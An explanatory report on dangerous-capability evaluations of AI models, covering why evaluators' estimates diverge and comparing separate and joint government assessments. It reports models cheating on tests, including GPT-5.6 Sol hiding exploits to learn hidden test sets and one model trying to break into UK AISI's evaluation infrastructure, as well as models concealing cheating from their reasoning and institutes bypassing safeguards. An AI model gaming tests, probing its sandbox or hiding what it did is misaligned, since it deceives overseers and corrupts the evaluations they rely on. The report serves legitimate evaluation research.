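# Separate evaluators or one advisory body: reporting disagreement over dangerous AI capabilities

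## What a dangerous-capability estimate is and why two teams get different ones

A dangerous-capability estimate is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of how much an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The teams that make these estimates, called evaluators, work in AI companies, government institutes and outside organisations. Companies use the estimates to help decide how to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments use them to help decide whether to restrict, license or allow it.

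Competent evaluators often reach different estimates of the same model's dangerous capabilities. A government can hear from each evaluator separately or ask one body for a single agreed estimate. To choose sensibly, it needs to know roughly why the estimates differ, because better testing can remove only some of the differences.

### How evaluators make an estimate

The UK government set up its own evaluator in November 2023, and it has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote before the name change, describes an evaluator's work stage by stage.

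A dangerous-capability estimate begins with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm with the AI model and by what route. Two teams can reach different estimates just because they chose different threat models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two threats: AI that automates AI research, and AI that copies itself and runs outside human control. For those threats, it judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. A team worried about novices making pathogens could have tested the same model and been alarmed without either team being wrong.

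Evaluators also use different tasks. They can't try out a large-scale attack, so they use stand-ins such as question sets and "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. Experts may also spend days probing a model by hand, or the team may run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with other resources, such as internet search. UK AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so it could infer little about other areas from a low score in one. Time also limits the choice of tasks. The institute expected automated tests to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and full expert probing or an uplift study to take several weeks.

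Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. Two teams with identical tasks but different elicitation budgets will get different scores, and the lower score may reflect only the smaller effort. UK AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker might. Scores come out too high if a team tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later uses for the test, so the institute uses separate tasks for each.

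Human experts then score the answers, or another language model does, using a marking scheme that experts wrote. The team also needs a baseline for comparison, which depends on small decisions about whether the people tested are experts or beginners, how long they get, whether they may use the internet, and whether they are paid to try hard. A score that looks alarming next to a beginner's can look ordinary next to a professional's.

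In the next step, which is the weakest, the team goes from a score on stand-in tasks to a claim about harm in the world. That harm also depends on things no test of the model can measure, such as who wants to attack and how good the defences are. Detailed threat models often need secret information about attackers, which a state institute can get more easily than a non-profit can. The two may therefore interpret the same score differently, for reasons the state institute cannot publish.

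The last step is to compare the estimate with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company or government has said that extra safeguards or restrictions apply. UK AISI said it aimed to decide in advance which test results would count as above a threshold. Without such a rule, people can argue over whether an uncertain estimate near the threshold exceeds it. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research, for example, is two years of progress in one, and METR's estimate of the speed-up in late 2026 ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps build better AI).

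### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people with relevant expertise on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

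P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the human time for a task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty in human hours. It does not tell anyone how long the model itself can keep running, a confusion that eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) took care to clear up.

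In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR used "cheating" to mean raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

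METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts, and worked out the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

One set of runs produced estimates for GPT-5.6 that differ by a factor of about 24. The lowest puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

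The formula helps to explain why the range is so wide. If a model fails most of the long tasks, the curve drops through 50% within the suite's range of task lengths, and the data locate that point reasonably well. If many of those failures are counted as successes, the curve hardly drops, so the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, where METR doesn't consider the suite reliable. Discarding those attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

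Each interval holds only if its own scoring rule is correct. A reader who saw only the top row would conclude that the answer very probably lay between 5 and 40 hours, but both of the other point estimates fall outside that range.

The right rule depends on what the estimate is for. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as set. But real attackers don't follow rules, and a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some skill at breaking into things, so a team assessing cyber threats might reasonably object to scoring the attempt as zero. However, the exploit may work only because the test is flawed, in which case it is poor evidence that the model could carry out a seven-week project. Discarding the attempts biases the estimate if models cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest. METR adds that its own prompts and task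 wording can influence how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and relied little on the time horizon.

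UK AISI has met the same problem in its cybersecurity tests. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model that the institute checked for cheating sometimes attempted it without being prompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. In one test that was misconfigured and impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. This attempt set off a security alert. More capable models did not cheat more often, which UK AISI takes to mean that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability.

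UK AISI had a language model read the full record of each run to find the attempts. This monitor misses some cases, so UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Simpler methods did worse. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out, although in some runs the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

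UK AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Its reviewers could still have missed some, and the institute expects its methods may work less well on more capable models. METR showed how much its result changed under each rule, while UK AISI tries to remove the cheating before it reports a result. A government that received only a number from each would not know that they had handled cheating differently.

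### Four kinds of disagreement

Disagreement over the score is the easiest kind to resolve. GPT-5.6 Sol is one example. A smaller one is the recent acceleration of progress in Anthropic's models, which Anthropic put at 1.7 times and METR at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the gap arose because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. More testing, shared transcripts and a list of what went into each calculation can settle most disputes like these, but the teams still have to agree on a scoring rule or publish the result under each rule, as METR did.

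People who accept a score can still disagree over what it implies outside the test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style horizons greatly overstate how long a task AI can finish in real research work. Naam's main evidence is from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is one commentator's calculation, and it is weakened by its reliance on company usage data, which reflect the jobs that staff choose to hand over. But METR shares the underlying complaint that tests favour tidy tasks which a computer can mark.

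More runs of the same tests would not help settle this second argument, but different tests might. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds "and are getting harder to measure". It used much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real work but harder to score, so they may reduce disagreement over what a score implies while increasing disagreement over the score itself.

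Two teams may also agree on what a model can do but differ on how likely anyone is to do harm with it, or how soon a danger will arrive. Responses to METR's November report on Anthropic differed in this way. After it came out, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that companies build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year at about one in three, Rodriguez reports. Even among people who worry most about such systems, the common view remained that the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Tests can narrow the range of some inputs to a probability, but they can't supply the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened, and forecasters who start from different assumptions will reach different estimates after reading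 the same report.

The fourth disagreement is over how much risk is acceptable, which testing cannot settle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard division between risk analysis, which works out how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and risk evaluation, which decides whether that risk is tolerable. A government can reasonably ask evaluators for the analysis. Deciding what is tolerable is political, because it weighs one group's safety against another's benefit. An evaluator who makes that decision without saying so, for example by calling a model "safe", takes it away from the people who are accountable for it.

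In practice all four tend to occur together. A phrase such as "moderate risk" in an agreed statement could hide a dispute about a marking scheme or about values. A minister would want to fund more tests in the first case and make a decision in the second.

### The evaluators and their access

Much of the variety in published estimates arises because evaluators specialise, and each uses the threat model it knows best. Two of the main evaluators belong to governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce, and UK AISI is its British counterpart. METR concentrates on how much AI systems can do on their own and whether they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their users or developers. SecureBio is a US non-profit that works on biological risks, and Irregular is a security company that tests how well models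 can attack computer systems. The companies that build the models also run their own tests.

What they can see of a model also differs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model itself into three depths. With black-box access an evaluator can put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access opens up everything that goes on inside the model during a calculation. Charnock and colleagues then combine these depths with the amount of background information a company shares, which gives three access levels:

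- AL1: black-box access with minimal information, enough for basic assurance and for finding obvious weaknesses.
- AL2: grey-box access with substantial information, which they consider within reach for companies now.
- AL3: white-box access with comprehensive information, which as of January 2026 no outside evaluator appeared to have tried on a closed commercial model.

A team's estimate depends on its access to the model and how long it has to test it. Extra training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so a grey-box team may report a higher ceiling than a black-box team for the same model. Access to next-word probabilities also lets a team measure performance with less random variation from fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but that Apollo and UK AISI had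 less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team has little chance to build new tests or rerun failed ones. A finding of "no dangerous capability" after a week is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding after a month, but readers can't tell from the headline finding alone how long the evaluation lasted.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without its safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning, all of which counts as black-box access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

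More access for evaluators does not necessarily mean that the public learns more. METR later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to training data, unreleased results and staff interviews. In exchange, the company could strike out anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic struck out a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Other evaluators therefore can't check the reasoning and have to take METR's word for more than METR would like. Mother Jones points out that this sort of access still depends on company policy.

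### Separate and unified assessment

In separate assessment, several evaluators reach and publish their own estimates. In unified assessment, a single body gives decision-makers one agreed estimate. Many real arrangements fall between the two. Two evaluators can run a joint test, which they plan or carry out together and report in one document, as UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor did in 2024. One body can write the main report and include a dissent, which is a named or attributed view that departs from the main conclusion. Or several teams can estimate separately and then pool their results by a stated rule, such as taking the median, while still showing the individual figures.

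The usual argument for having several evaluators is that their mistakes will cancel out. That depends on statistical independence, which means that one team's estimate being too high gives no hint about whether another's is too high as well. This has little to do with financial independence, which means that an evaluator's income does not depend on the company it assesses. A team that takes nothing from AI companies can still share errors with them, and with everyone else who uses the same tests, data, assumptions or funders. This is called correlated error.

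Different teams' estimates can come to share the same errors in several ways. UK AISI built a testing framework called Inspect and released it for other evaluators to use. This saves a great deal of duplicated work, but a flaw in the framework could affect many teams' results at once. The institute also wanted companies to share their internal results so that it could calibrate its own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for outside assessors, and METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores when its own measurement failed. These practices are all sensible, but each makes it more likely that the outside estimate will be wrong when the company's is.

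A short calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose n evaluators each produce an estimate whose error has variance s² (the average squared size of the random error), and suppose the errors of any two evaluators have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, divided by n²:

[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With four evaluators and r = 0, the average has 25% of the variance of a single estimate. With r = 0.6 it has 70%, which is worse than the 50% from two evaluators with unrelated errors. Adding more teams of the same kind hardly helps, since ten would still leave 64% and no number of teams would bring it below 60%. The value 0.6 is only illustrative. The formula covers only random error, so if every team's test misses the same ability, the average misses it too, however many teams there are.

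Correlation also reduces the disagreement a government sees among evaluators. The expected sample variance of their estimates is s²(1 − r), which at r = 0.6 is only 40% of what unrelated evaluators would show. Four teams that share a set of tests will therefore tend to agree closely, but their average will be less accurate than that of four teams whose estimates differ more. An official who takes close agreement as a sign of reliability will trust the less accurate group.

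## Separate and joint government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

In 2026 the American and British AI institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, tested leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro separately and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 jointly. Each institute published its own estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models, and the estimates appeared to differ. After assessing Kimi K3 in July, they published one document with a single set of findings. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no government can withdraw them after release.

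By then the institutes had been testing together for almost two years and had seen how much small differences in method can change a score.

### Joint tests in 2024 and 2025

UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), ran their first joint test on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and reported the results under its own name, but the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

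In cybersecurity, the new model did slightly worse than the best comparison model in the American tests and better in the British ones. It solved 32.5% of US AISI's 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. UK AISI set 47 challenges, 32 of which were private. At the level it calls "cybersecurity apprentice", the model solved 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model.

The American difference is one challenge (13 solved against 14), which is too small to mean anything. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculate the standard error of a score by dividing the spread of results across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 out of 40, that gives about 7.5 percentage points, three times the difference. The institutes note that this error mainly reflects which tasks happened to be in the set, so repeated attempts at the same 40 would not have reduced it much.

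The biology results can't be compared because UK AISI chose not to publish its findings. Both institutes found that they could get around the model's safeguards, US AISI with publicly known methods and UK AISI with a mixture of public and private ones. Their agreement carries some weight because the attacks were partly different. The institutes also warned readers not to treat any of the results as a sign that the model was safe to release. In December 2024, they again published independent tests in one report, this time for OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

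The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has ten members, ran exercises with a different purpose: to find out why its members' results differed. Some members tested the same model on the same questions. The American, British and Singaporean institutes describe the November 2024 pilot in the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0).

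| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The F1 score combines how much of the correct answer the model gave with how little it added beyond that. On the maths problems, the three teams' first results differed by more than five points. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how their programs picked out the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose by more than six points. If Singapore had been the only evaluator, it might well have reported 89.9% and had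 no reason to look for a fault.

The teams' scores on the reading test differed by more than nine points because US AISI had spent extra time on its prompts and let the model reason before answering. This time nobody had made a mistake. The gap came from a difference in elicitation, and it was far larger than the stated margins of error, which were under half a point. The teams responded by reporting how the model performed across the different strategies.

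The network's second exercise, in February 2025, had multilingual and cybersecurity strands. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on the multilingual strand, which tested how well safeguards worked in languages from Cantonese to Telugu and how reliably a language model could mark the answers. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cybersecurity.

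In the cybersecurity tests, the institutes varied the settings for two unnamed models on two public sets of hacking challenges. On the easier set, the original prompt worked best. Two prompts meant to be more helpful lowered one model's success rate from 67.5% to about 62%, and one of them lowered the other model's from 56.5% to 50.8%. Repeating the test up to five times reduced the uncertainty, but further repeats hardly helped. Doubling the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. This probably holds only for short tasks and the models of the time. A year later, UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single simulated attack. When Seah and colleagues analysed the settings together in one statistical model, the choice of benchmark mattered most. The only other significant effect was that one of the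 models did worse when its output was made more random.

A joint report signed by many institutes can depend on test runs by only a few of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of who did what in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the multilingual strand, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people marking the answers. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third, which the United States did not join. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing but, like Canada, has no documented model run in any of the exercises. A fault in Singapore's platform could have affected the results for all ten languages,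 though a reader might take the multilingual report for nine separate measurements because nine institutes signed it.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI, working alone, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly released American models (CAISI, 2026). In CAISI's tests, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's own published results would make the model about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

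CAISI fixed its list of nine benchmarks in five domains before it saw any results. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
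| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI built PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set consists of abstract reasoning tasks that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, although a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that the model was working properly. The cybersecurity figure of 32% is less certain than the others because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the results for the rest.

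CAISI then combined the scores by a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. An exam has to measure the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

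pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / [1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)]

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of results, which for this evaluation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. Each of the five domains counted equally, as did each benchmark within a domain. The method can place hard and easy benchmarks on the same scale. In a report for NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models of this general kind, partly because they show how difficult each task is and where the variation in scores comes from.

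CAISI converts the abilities into chess-style ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The formula gives each model a single ability rating across all subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it by 14 points in cybersecurity, so its rating doesn't describe its performance in either subject very well. This limitation matters to a government worried about one kind of harm.

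The last step turns ratings into months. CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date and draws a straight line through them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a later Chinese model, gives a fuller account of these lines and of the uncertainty bands around them. The lag is the horizontal distance on the chart, the time since the American frontier stood at the Chinese model's level. If R is the model's rating, F the frontier's rating on the day the model came out, and g the number of points the frontier gains in a month, then

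lag = (F − R) / g

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates 800 when the frontier is at 1,120. If the frontier gains 40 points a month, the model is 8 months behind. With the same scores, it is 5.3 months behind at 60 points a month and 10.7 months behind at 30. An error of 28 points in the model's rating would change the 8-month figure by only 0.7 months, so the assumed rate of progress can easily matter more than the precision of the tests. CAISI gives an interval for every rating but none for its eight-month estimate.

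The choice between points and months also affects whether the gap seems to be growing. Suppose Chinese companies always reach the American level eight months later. If the frontier gains 40 points a month, the gap is 320 points. If progress speeds up to 60 points a month, the gap grows to 480 points, but the lag is still eight months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's results as showing a widening gap, and objected that an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different benchmarks and scales, so both could be right.

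### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot see

The Decoder also suggested, without offering evidence, that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The criticism is hard to dismiss outright because CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench, so outsiders could not check whether the tasks were representative or whether the marking was fair to every model.

The published scores suggest that about half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's shortfall against Opus 4.6 comes from tests that the public can't inspect. CAISI's formula ranks models that attempt the same tasks by their weighted share of tasks solved. Averaging the scores in the table within each domain and then across domains gives Opus 4.6 about 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 63%, a gap of nearly 8 points. Without the two non-public benchmarks, the gap is about 4 points. This is only a rough check, since CAISI's fit also includes older benchmarks.

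Evaluators keep tests private because questions and answers that are online can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show memory more than skill. A company can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks without copying any answers. Compared with Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on the two private tests than on the public software and science tests, as one would expect if its public scores were inflated. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

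However, the private tests also measure different skills, so the pattern does not prove that the public scores were inflated. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed on the cybersecurity benchmark, whose challenges are public, which supports this doubt. Writing new questions of the same type as the public ones and seeing whether the model's score drops would be a better check. CAISI could also let UK AISI examine PortBench and report on it, which would give outsiders some assurance without releasing the tasks.

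### Two, five, seven or eight months

In July, UK AISI published its own figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The main finding is that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A closed model is one that people can use only through the company that made it. UK AISI tested only cybersecurity and said that its results allow no inference about other abilities.

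UK AISI used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model has to break into and move through. The main range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence for the lag because it has only a few of them.

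The range of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old model on the short tasks and an almost seven-month-old model on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. This implies that DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag there was more than seven months, outside the headline range.

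| Estimate | Lag in months | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | about 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks DeepSeek chose |
| CAISI | about 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains |
| UK AISI | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on short cyber tasks |
| UK AISI | 4 to 7 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks and a cyber range |
| Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Chinese models since 2023, on a general index |

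Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases its estimate on its own index of general capabilities. That estimate is an average over the years before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, so it can't be used to confirm or refute CAISI's figure of eight months, although that figure is well within Epoch's range.

Only the first two rows of the table really conflict. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results are both about the general ability of the same model, and they are six months apart. The dispute is over which benchmarks should count, since CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek on the one it reran as a check. CAISI has the better case because it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, whereas a company can choose which results to advertise.

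The findings of CAISI and UK AISI are compatible. They answered different questions, and they agree where their work overlaps most closely. Both assessed GLM-5.2 in July, and CAISI found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, as UK AISI had found on short tasks. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall ability two months further back, level with GPT-5.2. Most of the difference between CAISI's "eight months" and UK AISI's "four to seven" came from the choice of model and subject, though a minister who saw both figures might have thought the two bodies disagreed.

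Such figures also go out of date quickly. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month gap for open-weight models in general. It also cited a newer Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months as American companies made their models harder to copy.

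### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights public by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in time to warn people before anyone could download the model.

The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, has 41 tasks based on real security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches toward a working attack. The most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take control of the target. The other test, The Last Ones, had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

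| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had finished in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

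The institutes show 95% confidence intervals in their charts but don't give them in the text. For the full attack, the standard exact method gives an interval of 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten attempts and 26% to 88% for six in ten. These intervals overlap, so the counts alone don't clearly separate Kimi K3 from the best models. The zero out of 41 is stronger evidence of a gap, since the same method puts the true rate below about 9%, compared with 49% for the leading models, although all 41 tasks involve the same piece of software.

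UK AISI and CAISI called their work on Kimi K3 preliminary and said that the way the model was hosted had restricted which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider interval than the estimates for other models. The Last Ones has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route through the network. The evaluators had also switched off some of the safeguards on the American models, so the table compares Kimi K3 with versions of those models that the public can't use.

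The institutes reported no disagreement in the assessment. They also didn't identify which of them ran each test, although they did so in their 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI built The Last Ones, and CAISI had used ExploitBench in its report on GLM-5.2, so they may have divided the work and had nothing to disagree about. They may also have disagreed and settled it before publication. Readers can't tell which happened, so they can't treat the joint finding as independent confirmation by two evaluators.

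The joint assessment left at least one discrepancy unexplained. In its own report, dated 8 July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, the joint assessment gave it 24% and did not mention the earlier figure. The difference of about three points would not change any of the conclusions, and a small change in the set-up could account for it. But in its pilot, the network had traced differences like this to their cause and published the findings.

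### How officials used the findings

American politicians drew opposite lessons from the Kimi K3 assessment. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, reportedly used it to declare American dominance in AI. In a letter to the department in August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and described China's progress as a risk that CAISI was poorly prepared to handle. He also asked about press reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and that the agency had been blocked from publishing model assessments. The results support both readings, because Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models but could still break into a weak network.

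UK AISI and NDTV also interpreted the lag estimates differently. UK AISI presented its figure as a warning that cyber defenders had only a short time to prepare, and repeated the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic protections. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the same figure as evidence that China was closing in on the United States, with little indication that it covered only cybersecurity. NDTV also reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had cited the latest developments to argue that America must not let excessive regulation slow it down. He seems to have been responding more to the general excitement over Kimi K3 than to any government test.

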